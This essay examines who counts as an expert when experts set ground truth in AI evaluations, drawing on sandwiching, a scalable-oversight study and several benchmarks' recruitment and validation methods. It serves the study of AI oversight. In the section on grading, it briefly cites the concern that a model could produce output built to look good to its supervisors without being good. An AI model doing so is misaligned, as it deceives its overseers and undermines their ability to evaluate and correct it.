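# Who counts as an expert when experts set the right answers in AI evaluation

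## What the expert tier does in an evaluation

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its responses against answers already accepted as correct. Sometimes the result is easy to check, as when a Go program wins or loses a game. Questions in law, medicine or laboratory biology mostly can't be checked mechanically, so researchers turn to people who know the field. These people are the expert tier of the evaluation, whose judgement counts as correct or as the standard to reach. The answers used to score everyone else are the ground truth. The procedure that produces those answers is the reference standard, which can range from one professor's opinion to a vote of five doctors or the answer sheet of an old exam.

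MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, draws most of its questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. One question is about a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. Test-takers must pick the leadership style that got the most work out of the experiment's participants: laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, or a mix of laissez-faire and democratic. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had paid participants answer MMLU questions with help from an AI chat assistant. The assistant told one participant that the group with a democratic leader was the most productive. The participant cleared the conversation and asked whether the authoritarian style had produced the most work. The assistant said no, and this time ranked a "participative" style above both the authoritarian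 and democratic ones. The participant chose "democratic", but the answer sheet lists "authoritarian" as correct.

The two replies conflict, which might have been a warning. But comparing them would not have helped much, because both rule out the option on the answer sheet. Confidence doesn't settle which answer is right either. On 84 MMLU answers, the participants' pooled confidence reached the maximum of 99%, and 81% of those answers were right.

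Whoever wrote the practice test decided that "authoritarian" was the correct answer. Bowman and colleagues took that answer from the dataset and did not have a psychologist rule on the question.

### Sandwiching

The experiment was a first attempt at a design that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had proposed a year earlier in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She started from the language model GPT-3, which had learned from a great deal of medical text and might give better health advice than strangers on a forum. She asked how the people supervising the model could tell whether it was giving the best advice it could if they knew less about illness than it did.

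Cotra suggested that researchers "sandwich" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the other group's judgements. In her coding example, researchers first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. Then people who cannot code try to get the same performance out of a model by some other process, perhaps with AI tools that explain technical terms, or by splitting the problem among many people. She sketched the same approach for physics or economics questions, and for translation by people who barely know one of the two languages. In the comments on her post, she agreed with a reader that the non-experts' training process should contain no data from the experts. Otherwise, a success could just mean that expert knowledge had leaked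 in.

Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of that skill or knowledge, but can't be relied on to use it as intended. The experts have everything they need to oversee the model, and make an honest effort to do so. In an inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts review the model's behaviour only after that, and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. An outer loop repeats this with different oversight methods. It ends with a verdict on whether any of them is good enough and, if none is, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do.

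The experts decide whether the experiment succeeded, and no one in the design checks their judgment. Bowman and colleagues describe expert evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. That is a reasonable way to set up the experiment, but a correct answer that a non-expert and a model reach together counts as a failure if the experts get the question wrong. The protocol also requires the experts to be competent and to act in good faith, without including a test for either.

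For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts. They gave one group 100 MMLU questions and another group 100 questions from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. On MMLU, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model's help, and a confidence-weighted vote of the assisted participants reached 78%. The model alone scored 66% at best. The published expert figure used for comparison, 90%, was the MMLU creators' hypothesis about how a committee of experts would do, and nobody had measured it.

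The bottom tier got much stricter treatment. Each group began with five people, and in each one of them did far better unaided than the rest: 84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results, because a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who really lack something the model has. They decided who was a non-expert by looking at scores, while the expert tier on MMLU rested on a guess. (One of the excluded participants came within six points of that guess, apparently through a talent for trivia.)

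On QuALITY, the tiers differed in reading time rather than specialist knowledge. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer the questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five minutes.

Sandwiching works only while some people are still better than the model at the task. Cotra thought that methods that worked under this condition had a good chance of still working once models became somewhat better than those people, but there would then be no expert tier to confirm it.

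### Four jobs that share the word "expert"

In sandwiching, experts have one job, at the end. Evaluations in general use experts for at least four jobs, and each job introduces different errors. Researchers who report having "used experts" may mean any of these jobs.

Some experts write questions and their answer keys. A key can be plainly wrong because its author misremembered or the field has moved on. A subtler error is to treat one defensible reading as the only one. Another MMLU question in the same experiment asks why Max Weber said that all knowledge is "value-relevant". The key has "theorists interpret the world in terms of their own values", and a rejected option has "knowledge refers to people and their values". A Weber scholar might dispute that. The philosophy paper *What is an expert?* holds that experts can legitimately disagree, and a key written by one person doesn't show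 any such disagreement.

Other experts validate answers by attempting the question or reviewing the key, and the project then keeps, changes or drops the item. How much this helps depends on whether the validator makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose the author and the validator each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and the validator's errors are independent of the author's and spread evenly over the wrong options. The validator will then endorse a wrong key on about one question in 300 (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3). If both learned the subject from the same outdated textbook and make identical mistakes, the validator will endorse every wrong key, and one question in ten will stay wrong.

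In this example, the independent validator objects to about 19% of the questions, but the answer key was right in nearly half of those cases. Dropping every disputed question would throw out many good ones, probably the harder ones, and leave a test of what the validator happens to know. Many projects therefore add adjudication, in which the experts discuss the disagreement or a further expert decides it.

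Validation can catch errors just by having people attempt the questions. MMLU came out in 2020, and two years later Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to ask human participants to answer it. Their pilots turned up recurring formatting errors, and the benchmark's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones. The participants were chosen for not knowing the subject, so they were unlikely to find errors of substance.

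A third use of experts is to take the test themselves, which sets the human score that a model has to reach. A mistake in that score doesn't affect the answer key, but it changes how a model's score is interpreted. The assisted participants' 78% on MMLU looks well short of expert level if experts score 90%, but would look close to it if a real committee scored 82%. Errors in the answer key also lower the experts' score. If the key is wrong on five questions out of a hundred, an expert who answers every question correctly scores 95%.

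Finally, experts grade open-ended work, such as essays, research plans and medical advice. There may be no key before the model answers, and the grade itself is the ground truth. This seems the most delicate of the four jobs, because a grader, unlike someone who writes a key in advance, reads the model's answer while forming a judgement and can be influenced by fluent, confident prose. A reader of Cotra's post thought the whole approach was most likely to fail this way, with people getting output designed to look good to its supervisors without being good. Graders can also miss work that is better than their own. Cotra noted that the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. In Go, players can learn from the final score that the move was good, but a grader who undervalues an unusual research plan may never find out.

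### Credentials, reputation and accuracy

People use the word "expert" in at least three senses: someone who holds a credential, such as a degree, a licence or a post; someone whose peers recognise them as an expert; and someone who gives accurate answers. A project that selects for one of these does not automatically get the others. The philosophy paper *Experts* firmly distinguishes being an expert from having the reputation of one. It also treats expertise as always limited to a domain, sometimes a very narrow task, so a person can only be called an expert with respect to a particular domain.

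Reputation and credentials partly overlap. *Expert Status and Performance* reports on workshops in which life scientists rated how well they expected one another to perform. In the first three, those ratings correlated with years of experience at between 0.49 and 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of 0.5 means that experience accounts for about a quarter of the variation in reputation. The correlation with publications was less consistent. It was 0.59 in one workshop and slightly negative in another, though the second had only 13 people. Peers' ratings correlated more strongly with people's ratings of themselves, at 0.68 to 0.85. Experts and their peers seem to largely agree on who is good, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

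Evidence on whether credentials predict accuracy is mixed. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people made numerical estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. People with the title of professor or doctor were not clearly more accurate than the others, and neither age nor affiliation made a clear difference. People with at least one published report or paper were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched their results better. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that people with a relevant formal qualification diagnosed wounds more accurately, while work experience made no significant difference. A qualification in the task at hand may predict accuracy better than a general title does, but two studies on such different tasks can't establish that.

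Selecting experts directly for accuracy requires questions whose answers are already known, and projects call in experts mostly because they don't have those answers. Some projects partly measure accuracy with seeded questions, which are items with known answers hidden among the real ones. Many fall back on credentials and reputation.

### Doing a specialism and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) distinguish two kinds of expertise within a field, and the distinction bears directly on the four jobs. Contributory expertise is knowing enough to contribute to the field's science. Interactional expertise is knowing enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that science, and to analyse their field as a sociologist would. Neither requires a certificate. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated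 the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, local sheep farmers knew more in some respects than the government's scientists about how sheep and rainwater behaved there. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts, but the scientists turned them away, and a credential check would have excluded them too.

Collins is the best-known case of interactional expertise. He spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their physics, and then passed as one of them in an imitation game, a test in which judges compare written answers from a real practitioner and a pretender. Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I* that the rules excluded mathematical and personal questions, and that the organisers edited the answers to remove giveaways of style. Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis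 for himself, an attempt he and Evans call futile, and got into a heated argument with the physicists.

Collins and Evans have given different answers on how well someone who can talk a field's language but does not practise it can judge work in it. In 2002 they suggested that in science, more than in art, the people who do the work might make better judges than informed critics. By 2015 they held that interactional expertise, an understanding gained through conversation alone, can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. They also pointed out that peer review would be impossible without it, since reviewers often assess kinds of work they do not do themselves. They present the strongest version of the claim, that nobody could tell the two kinds of expert apart in a purely verbal test, as a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

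The right kind of expert for an evaluation probably depends on the job. Someone with interactional expertise may be able to grade a written explanation of a method. But if the job is to write the answer key to a question about why a particular laboratory procedure keeps failing, it seems safer to ask someone who has watched it fail.

Collins and Evans argue that in technical decisions of public concern, scientists outside their own specialism have nothing special to offer as scientists. They add that the scientists who are most certain about a live dispute are usually one step away from the research. These scientists learn about it from journals and colleagues, and so miss most of the counter-arguments. A project that settles disagreements by asking which expert is surer could therefore adopt the answer of the one who knows the dispute least well.

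## Credentials and experience as entry requirements

Projects usually decide who counts as an expert before anyone answers a question, by setting an entry requirement such as a degree, a licence or some years of practice. Four recent benchmarks had very different requirements, but the people who met them are called experts in all four.

For *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, had professionals turn problems from their own work into 1,346 open-ended tasks in fields such as law, finance and medicine. The professionals also wrote reference answers and finalized the scoring checklists. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could rewrite a missing piece of code from a research paper on language models. Researchers in that field prepared the tasks and graded some of the agents' code. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in *M2-Verify*,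 which came from a largely automated process, by asking people whether scientific figures supported claims about them. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had people with legal training judge whether fictional AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act.

### What the rules ask for

Yan and colleagues asked for a research record. Each annotator had to meet at least two of three conditions:

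- a PhD, or several peer-reviewed publications, in a relevant discipline;
- at least two first-authored papers at leading conferences or journals in the past five years;
- experience of reviewing for one of those venues, or comparable standing in the field.

The conditions overlap, because anyone with two first-authored papers at a leading conference also has more than one peer-reviewed publication. Those two papers are therefore nearly always enough to qualify. People can also qualify by combining a PhD or several publications with reviewing experience. A doctoral student with two first-authored conference papers and a professor who last wrote a first-authored paper ten years ago could both qualify, though they probably know different things about how the code behind a recent paper works. Yan and colleagues say the work needs PhD-level expertise, but their rule doesn't require a PhD.

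ByteDance Seed put more weight on practice and required at least three years of it from everyone. How much expertise that indicates depends on the profession. For example, in many countries a doctor three years out of medical school is still in training. *Xpertbench* also reports that its contributors hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences, and that about 61% of them have ties to leading Chinese universities.

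Those numbers describe the whole pool of contributors, who may have quite different credentials from the people who wrote a particular answer. The medical licences are relevant to only 75 healthcare tasks, less than 6% of the benchmark. There are more than twice as many licences as healthcare tasks, and because each contributor could submit up to three tasks, as few as 25 people could have written them all. Education is the largest domain, with 329 tasks, but the account of recruitment mentions no teaching qualifications.

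Ansari and colleagues recruited 92 people through Prolific, an online platform where researchers find paid study participants, and used its filters to select them by degree. For medical claims, participants needed a graduate or doctoral degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences. For all other claims, any graduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics was enough, although the claims ranged from economics to quantum physics. Participants also had to live in the United States and have a lot of experience on the platform. They averaged about 2,524 approved submissions, which suggests that they were careful study participants but does not show whether they had relevant skills, such as reading a CT scan.

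Marino and colleagues settled for general legal training because they found very few people who knew the AI Act and were also willing and able to do long stretches of annotation. Their six annotators were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and one law student. All six listed regulation among their specialisms, but only two named AI regulation in particular. Marino and colleagues also interviewed six compliance experts about the documents that assessors read, but none of those experts scored the test material.

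That choice matters more for the annotators' plausibility scores than for their compliance scores. For plausibility, they rated how closely each document resembled something a large European company might really give its compliance assessor. A law degree helps in judging compliance, but judging plausibility seems to require having seen a good number of such documents, which a student may never have done. One excerpt, about a traffic-monitoring system, received plausibility scores of 2, 3 and 5 out of 5.

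### What anyone checked

A project can set a demanding requirement without checking whether people meet it. A credential check means confirming a person's degree, licence, publications or employment from evidence other than their own word. None of the four projects describes a credential check in its account of recruitment, although they differ a lot in what they did instead.

According to *Xpertbench*, ByteDance Seed gave applicants an exam in their own field, then a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior annotator reviewed the trial and sent weak work back for revision or rejected it. The trial can catch problems that the exam would miss, since someone may know tax law very well and still write a task that nobody can score. Testing also makes the credential less important, because a person who invented a licence would still have to pass.

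It is hard to say how strict this screening was, because the account of recruitment gives no pass mark or failure rate. Applicants could revise a failed trial, so the second step was partly training. The screening also depended on earlier judgments about expertise, since someone had to write the exam's answer key and someone had to decide which annotators were senior enough to review the others. The account doesn't explain how either happened, or how the team confirmed licences and years of practice.

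Ansari and colleagues call their 92 participants verified domain experts. They describe the Prolific filters but no test of subject knowledge or inspection of degrees, so the verification depends on whatever Prolific did to confirm its members' claims. A check seems to have been most needed in this case, because strangers who need a particular degree to get paid work have an obvious reason to claim one.

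Marino and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators described their own specialisms. They focused on training and review after recruitment. A co-author with legal training taught a session on the Act, the instructions told annotators to study it for an hour before starting, and a co-author with a law degree reviewed the quality of the labels. This kind of training can give annotators the same understanding of the task, but if the teacher has misread an article of the Act, it may make them agree more without making them more accurate.

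Yan and colleagues could easily have checked their annotators' publications, since anyone can look up a conference paper and its list of authors. They describe no procedure for this, but they may not have needed one. According to the paper's ethics statement, the project's co-authors did all the annotation and evaluation, and people tend to know what their co-authors have published.

### What readers can find out

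Even without a credential check, readers can partly judge an expert tier if they know who was in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers' chemical and biological evaluations, covers this information for human baselines, which are the scores of people who take the same test as the model. Under the standard, developers report how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. They also describe the conditions of the human test, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test. Developers without a human baseline explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. If they compare the model with expert judgements instead, they describe how they obtained those judgements.

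This rule is about disclosure, so a developer could probably meet the item on qualifications by writing "ten virologists with PhDs, recruited online" without checking any diplomas. That description would still be better than "experts", because a reader could ask whether virologists were the right people for the questions.

Readers can't tell whether the experts' qualifications match the questions unless a report includes some of the questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Providing example questions was one of the areas where the industry as a whole was weaker.

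AIReg-Bench and LMR-Bench fall outside a standard for chemistry and biology, but they show how much a few lines of disclosure can help. In AIReg-Bench, Marino and colleagues list the legal training and specialisms of each of their six annotators, so readers can quickly see that only two were qualified lawyers.

LMR-Bench is unclear about how many experts it used. In the main text, Yan and colleagues write that they formed a group of 12 researchers as co-authors and annotators. An appendix describes a panel of 30 specialists from various institutions, three of whom examined each paper, and this is where the two-of-three rule appears. A discussion of the results refers to four human annotators. The ethics statement implies that the experts were all co-authors, but the paper has only 14 authors, so this can't be true of a panel of 30. The three figures may describe different groups doing different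 jobs, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the rule applied to the people who built the tasks, those who reviewed them, or both.

### Do credentials predict accuracy?

All these rules assume that people with better credentials give better answers. In 2010, Mark Burgman and eight colleagues ran six workshops for *Expert Status and Performance* in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 participants from fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. The workshops showed that life scientists largely agree on who the best experts are, and also tested whether the highly rated people were right more often.

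Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10. In workshops where most people had never met, they based these ratings on introductions of about a minute. They then answered between five and ten factual questions from their field, all with numerical answers that the researchers could find in sources such as unpublished results or regulatory databases. For each question, participants gave a lowest and highest realistic value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value fell within that range. After seeing everyone's answers, and in most cases discussing them, they answered again in private.

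To score accuracy, Burgman and his colleagues scaled each best guess by the range of the group's values, including the true value. They then took the logarithm of the ratio between the guess and the truth, ignored whether the guess was too high or too low, and averaged the results across questions. A perfect score is 0. The method keeps one wild guess from dominating a person's result.

The table gives the correlation between people's peer ratings and their accuracy. Its signs are the reverse of those in the original, so a positive number means higher-rated people were more accurate.

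| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ecology and frog biology | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

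None of these correlations is statistically significant, and *Expert Status and Performance* concludes that status is a poor guide to performance. That seems broadly right, but in most of the comparisons the highly rated people tended to do better. The average correlation, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion, so status would account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, which is very little but may not be zero.

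The workshops were also too small to detect a moderate effect. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and with 13 people, about 0.55. Scores on a test of five to ten questions also depend a lot on luck, which hides real differences between people. The results are good evidence that reputation isn't a strong guide to accuracy, but much weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

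The study also bears more directly on entry rules based on seniority than on those based on degrees. The table compares accuracy with peer ratings, which rose with years of experience in all six workshops, with a correlation as high as 0.84 in one. The ratings were clearly related to academic qualifications in only two workshops, and in the other four the correlation was 0.20 or less. Burgman and his colleagues explain that in two of the workshops everyone already had a relevant postgraduate qualification, so participants could not use qualifications to tell one another apart.

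The frog biology workshop shows how unstable the link between ratings and accuracy can be. Higher-rated participants were slightly less accurate before discussion but more accurate afterwards, because several of the most experienced participants improved a lot once they had clarified the questions and heard other opinions. They may have known the answers all along and misunderstood the questions. With 13 people, a few such cases are enough to reverse the result.

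A project that needs a single answer can average the group's answers after discussion instead of picking the most eminent person. In *Expert Status and Performance*, this average did about as well as the highest-rated person's initial answers, or better, except in the workshop on risk analysis, where the highest-rated person came out slightly ahead.

Burgman later made a broader claim in a Cambridge Blog post, *harnessing the power of experts* (2015). He said that five groups working independently on a US intelligence project had all found that experience, publications, memberships and status did not indicate how well a person could predict or judge an unknown fact. This claim deserves less weight than the workshops because it is a participant's own summary and includes no figures. The post is also largely about predicting future outcomes, where even the best-informed person has to guess.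 Someone writing an answer key about an established laboratory method is usually in a better position.

Experience probably helps most in work where people find out about their mistakes. *Expert Status and Performance* gives the example of weather forecasters, who make predictions under their own names and learn within days whether they were right. Programmers who run their code get feedback even faster, which is some reason to trust experienced researchers to prepare LMR-Bench's tasks. In AIReg-Bench, even a lawyer who specialized in AI regulation had never seen a judge confirm or reject their reading of the AI Act because, as Marino and colleagues point out, the courts had not yet interpreted it.

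### Letting people in and ranking them

Someone who favours credentials can fairly reply to the workshop results that there were no laypeople for comparison, since the organisers had invited all the participants for their relevant training and experience. *Expert Status and Performance* accepts that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. A credential might keep out people who don't know the subject without showing who knows it best. A driving licence similarly keeps many bad drivers off the road but is little help in judging which of two licensed drivers is better.

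Requiring a degree can raise the share of capable people in a project. Suppose 100 people apply to write an answer key, 30 of them know the subject well enough, and the relevant degree is one that 90% of the capable people and 20% of the others have. If the project requires the degree, it admits 27 capable people and 14 others, which raises the capable share from 30% to 66%. It also turns away three capable people, as the government's scientists turned away the Cumbrian sheep farmers.

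After that, the degree can't narrow the group any further, because everyone left has one. If the project then adds an exam that separates people equally well and makes different mistakes from the degree, about 24 capable people and 3 others will remain, so roughly 90% of the group will be capable. This is the main argument for ByteDance Seed's approach of asking for credentials and then testing people. The gain will be smaller if the exam covers the same textbook material that people once crammed for their degrees.

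The reply works better for degrees than for years of practice. All six workshops included both people with no relevant experience and people with at least 37 years of it. If a minimum amount of experience mattered, including beginners should have strengthened the correlations, but it did so only weakly. This may be partly because organisers invited beginners who were unusually good. Even so, the results give little support for requiring three years of practice rather than one.

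Researchers also still have to show that a given minimum requirement is high enough. In M2-Verify, two people independently judged each of 200 claims without seeing the label. Ansari and colleagues report that the two judgments matched on 79.6% of the general-science claims and 65.4% of the medical ones. They call this substantial agreement, but two people choosing at random between "supported" and "refuted" would agree half the time.

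Agreement can give a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose there are only two possible answers, everyone is right with the same probability *p*, and people make their mistakes independently. Two people then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 79.6% implies that each person is right about 88% of the time, and agreement of 65.4% implies about 78%. On this estimate, people with graduate degrees in medicine, nursing or health sciences misjudged more than one medical claim in five. If they tended to make the same mistakes, the true error rate was higher. (This ignores a third option that participants had, which was to say that they couldn't verify the claim.)

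Ansari and colleagues attribute the lower medical figure to the complexity and subjectivity of medical images, which could well be part of the reason. But one of their sample items shows two CT scans taken eight months apart and asks whether the disease is stable. A radiologist and a nurse with a master's degree both pass the filter for that question, and the published figures don't separate them.

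In a later round, participants saw the label with the claim and accepted 84.9% of the medical labels. Ansari and colleagues interpret the rise from 65.4% as a sign that the task had become easier. However, the earlier figure measures how often two people agree, while the later one measures how often one person agrees with a label. Someone who is right 78% of the time will agree with a correct label 78% of the time, so much of the rise could come from the change of measure. Some of the rest may come from people deferring to the label they were shown.

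AIReg-Bench raises a similar doubt about its annotators. Three of the six annotators scored each document for compliance from 1 to 5, and the median of their scores became the ground truth. Marino and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The result was 0.651, which they consider too low for strong conclusions. Two annotators accounted for much of the disagreement, one tending to score about 0.9 points low and the other about 0.6 points high. Leaving them out would have raised alpha to 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept both to avoid choosing annotators after seeing the results.

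That was the more honest choice, but the analysis doesn't connect the two biases with anyone's qualifications, so it can't show whether the strict scorer was a lawyer or the student. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so the benchmark treats the system as very probably compliant. If only the person who gave it a 1 understood the article in question, the ground truth is wrong.

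The median gives the student's score the same weight as a qualified lawyer's. The workshop results make this easier to defend, as long as all six annotators knew enough to do the job. Their degrees make that plausible, but a short test on the Act would have been better evidence.

People who meet a demanding entry requirement can still grade differently. Yan and colleagues found that human grades of the agents' code contradicted those of an AI judge 9.5% of the time. The rate was about 16% for two of the four human graders and, assuming all four graded the same amount, about 3% for the other two. The conflicts clustered on particular papers, so differences between the papers may explain more of this gap than differences between the graders. Yan and colleagues also found that graders often accepted unfamiliar but plausible code as logically correct even when its output was wrong. Strong publication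 records didn't prevent this mistake, which running the code would reveal.

ByteDance Seed gave seniority a larger role than the other projects did. Its senior experts reviewed trial tasks and spot-checked about 30% of the scoring checklists. The recruitment section of *Xpertbench* doesn't define "senior". The arrangement makes sense if these were people whose earlier work had held up well. But if they only had longer CVs, the workshops give little reason to prefer their judgment to the average of several colleagues' judgments.

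## Testing experts on questions with known answers

Projects that don't want to rely on credentials alone can test people on questions with known answers, either in an exam before the work starts or by mixing these questions into the work.

An exam can miss mistakes that people make on the job. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examines 11 experts who gave evidence in one Australian case, and reports information about tested ability for only three. One of the three, a bloodstain specialist, had completed a written and practical assessment. After classifying stains on the witness stand, the specialist conceded that some of their earlier classifications in the case were incorrect. The assessment was evidence that the specialist knew the method, but it didn't measure how often they applied it correctly in casework, as hidden questions with known answers could have.

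In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid questions with known answers in a task where experts had good reason to do well. The researchers were building a benchmark for software that checks deep research reports, which are long, referenced surveys that AI systems write after searching the web. To score the software, they needed people to decide which sentences in such reports were true.

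Huang and colleagues recruited current PhD students who had a first-author publication and reviewing experience in their area. Each expert wrote six research questions on topics they knew well, and three AI systems wrote reports answering them. The expert then picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system, and judged about 40 sentences per report against the scientific literature. Huang and colleagues never state how many experts took part, but the test set has 15 reports, at three per expert, so there were presumably five.

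Seeded claims made up about a quarter of the items, and Huang and colleagues planned to include one true claim for every four false ones. They made each false claim by altering a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed a sentence that named persistence as one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores so that it called persistence the main factor. For the true claims, they chose narrow, cited statements, such as a specific statistic, and checked that the cited source supported them. The final test set had 143 seeded claims, 120 of them false.

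The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they still judged only 87 of the 143 seeded claims (60.8%) correctly, and they reported high confidence in their judgments.

### What planted errors measure

The mix of seeded claims was far from ordinary. Someone who rejected every seeded claim without reading any would have scored 84%. The 60.8% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of ordinary claims that an expert gets right.

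The score mostly reflects how often the experts caught planted errors. They caught between 64 of the 120 errors (53%), if they accepted all 23 true claims, and 87 (73%), if they rejected all 23. Careful people rarely reject every true statement, so the real figure is probably nearer 53%.

The same people would score much higher on ordinary claims. Suppose they accepted 21 of the 23 true claims (91%) and caught 66 of the 120 errors (55%), which also adds up to 87 correct answers. Without the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. With that mix, these experts would be right about 81% of the time (0.73 × 0.91 + 0.27 × 0.55), assuming real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones.

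Huang and colleagues conclude that labels from unaided experts are too unreliable for a benchmark of this kind. That seems right even after this correction, because a benchmark for error-checking software isn't much use if its own labels miss close to half of the errors. They also had a good reason to plant so many false claims, since at the natural rate they would have needed about 440 seeded claims to include 120 false ones. But the 23 true claims are too few to estimate how often experts reject something true, and a single overall score mixes the ability to catch false claims with the ability to accept true ones.

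People who are good at recognizing correct work may not be better at finding errors. *Don't overthink it* tested people on finding errors in diagrams of business processes. The high-performing experts did better than other participants on diagrams without errors, but they didn't find errors more often than the underperforming experts did. A project that screened people with only faulty diagrams could therefore hire a different group from one that used error-free diagrams.

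### Checking the same claims again

After the unaided round, the experts went through three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent gave its own verdict on every claim, with reasons. Where the agent disagreed with the current label, an expert compared the two sets of reasons and either kept the label or changed it. The agents got stronger from round to round, but the experts weren't told how good they were, only that both the agents and their own earlier labels contained mistakes. Accuracy on the seeded claims rose to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and finally to 90.9%, or 130 out of 143. (Huang and colleagues speak of four rounds because they count the unaided one.)

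The experts do not appear to have simply deferred to the agent in the first audit round. The published percentages imply that the agent disagreed with them on 63 seeded claims and was right about 40. Accepting every objection would have given the experts 40 correct labels on these claims, and ignoring them all would have given 23. They ended up with 51, because they adopted 32 of the agent's 40 correct verdicts and kept 19 of the 23 labels they had already got right.

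It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the agents' help, because the experts also got another look at claims they had already studied. Huang and colleagues report no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent. Some people might have caught a swapped citation on a second reading, especially if they knew that someone disputed the sentence. In the first audit round, the expert and the agent were both wrong about 16 seeded claims, and the experts corrected none of them. Probably nobody reread those claims, since the procedure sends only disagreements to the expert, so the result doesn't show that a second reading is no help.

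The seeded claims also stayed the same throughout. By the end, three different agents had been able to object to each one, and the experts could remember their earlier reasoning. The 90.9% therefore measures how accurate these 143 labels had become, not how accurately the experts would audit a new report. Huang and colleagues could have measured that by adding new seeded claims in the last round. The figure also may not carry over to the benchmark's ordinary claims, because fewer of those are false and a larger share of an agent's objections to them is therefore likely to be mistaken.

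The project took more than 400 expert-hours, including work by the team's own annotators on a separate set of 323 claims. The unaided round took 65.5% of the experts' time on the test set. Even if all 400 hours had gone to the test set, that round would have averaged about 25 minutes for each of its 621 claims, but Huang and colleagues say a hard claim can take hours.

To check whether a few unusual reports might explain the gains, they also repeatedly drew 15 reports at random from the 15 they had, with repeats allowed. The last round's gain of 4.9 points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points. But this calculation treats three reports checked by the same person as independent, and it can't make up for having perhaps five experts in total.

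### How long a test has to be

If there were five experts, each judged about 29 seeded claims, which isn't many for measuring one person's accuracy. A score of 61% on 29 independent questions has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

Projects that use a test to decide whom to hire face the same problem. If a person answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of their other answers, their probability of getting exactly *k* out of *n* right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from *n*. Adding this up for every score from the pass mark to *n* gives the probability of passing.

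| Questions | Pass mark | Someone right 80% of the time passes | Someone right 60% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 63% | 5% |
| 40 | 32 | 59% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 14 | 91% | 25% |
| 40 | 28 | 96% | 13% |
| 100 | 70 | 99% | 2.5% |

A 20-question test with a pass mark of 16 rejects nearly all of the weaker candidates, but also more than a third of the good ones. Doubling the test's length while keeping the pass mark at 80% doesn't help the good candidates, because they answer 80% of questions correctly on average and a longer test only brings their scores closer to that figure. To separate the two groups, the pass mark has to be between their average scores. With a pass mark of 70%, going from 20 questions to 100 cuts the good candidates' failure rate from 9% to less than 1%, and the weaker candidates' pass rate from 25% to 2.5%.

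A test that only 5% of weak candidates pass can still admit many of them if enough apply. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 10 answer correctly 80% of the time and 90 answer correctly 60% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, about six of the stronger candidates and five of the weaker ones will pass. Retakes make this worse, because a weaker candidate who can take five different versions of the test has a 23% chance of passing at least one.

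These figures assume every question gives new information. Questions about the same report or paper often don't, because a person who misunderstands it will get several of them wrong. If the 20 questions come in groups of five, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.25, the test is about as informative as one with 10 independent questions.

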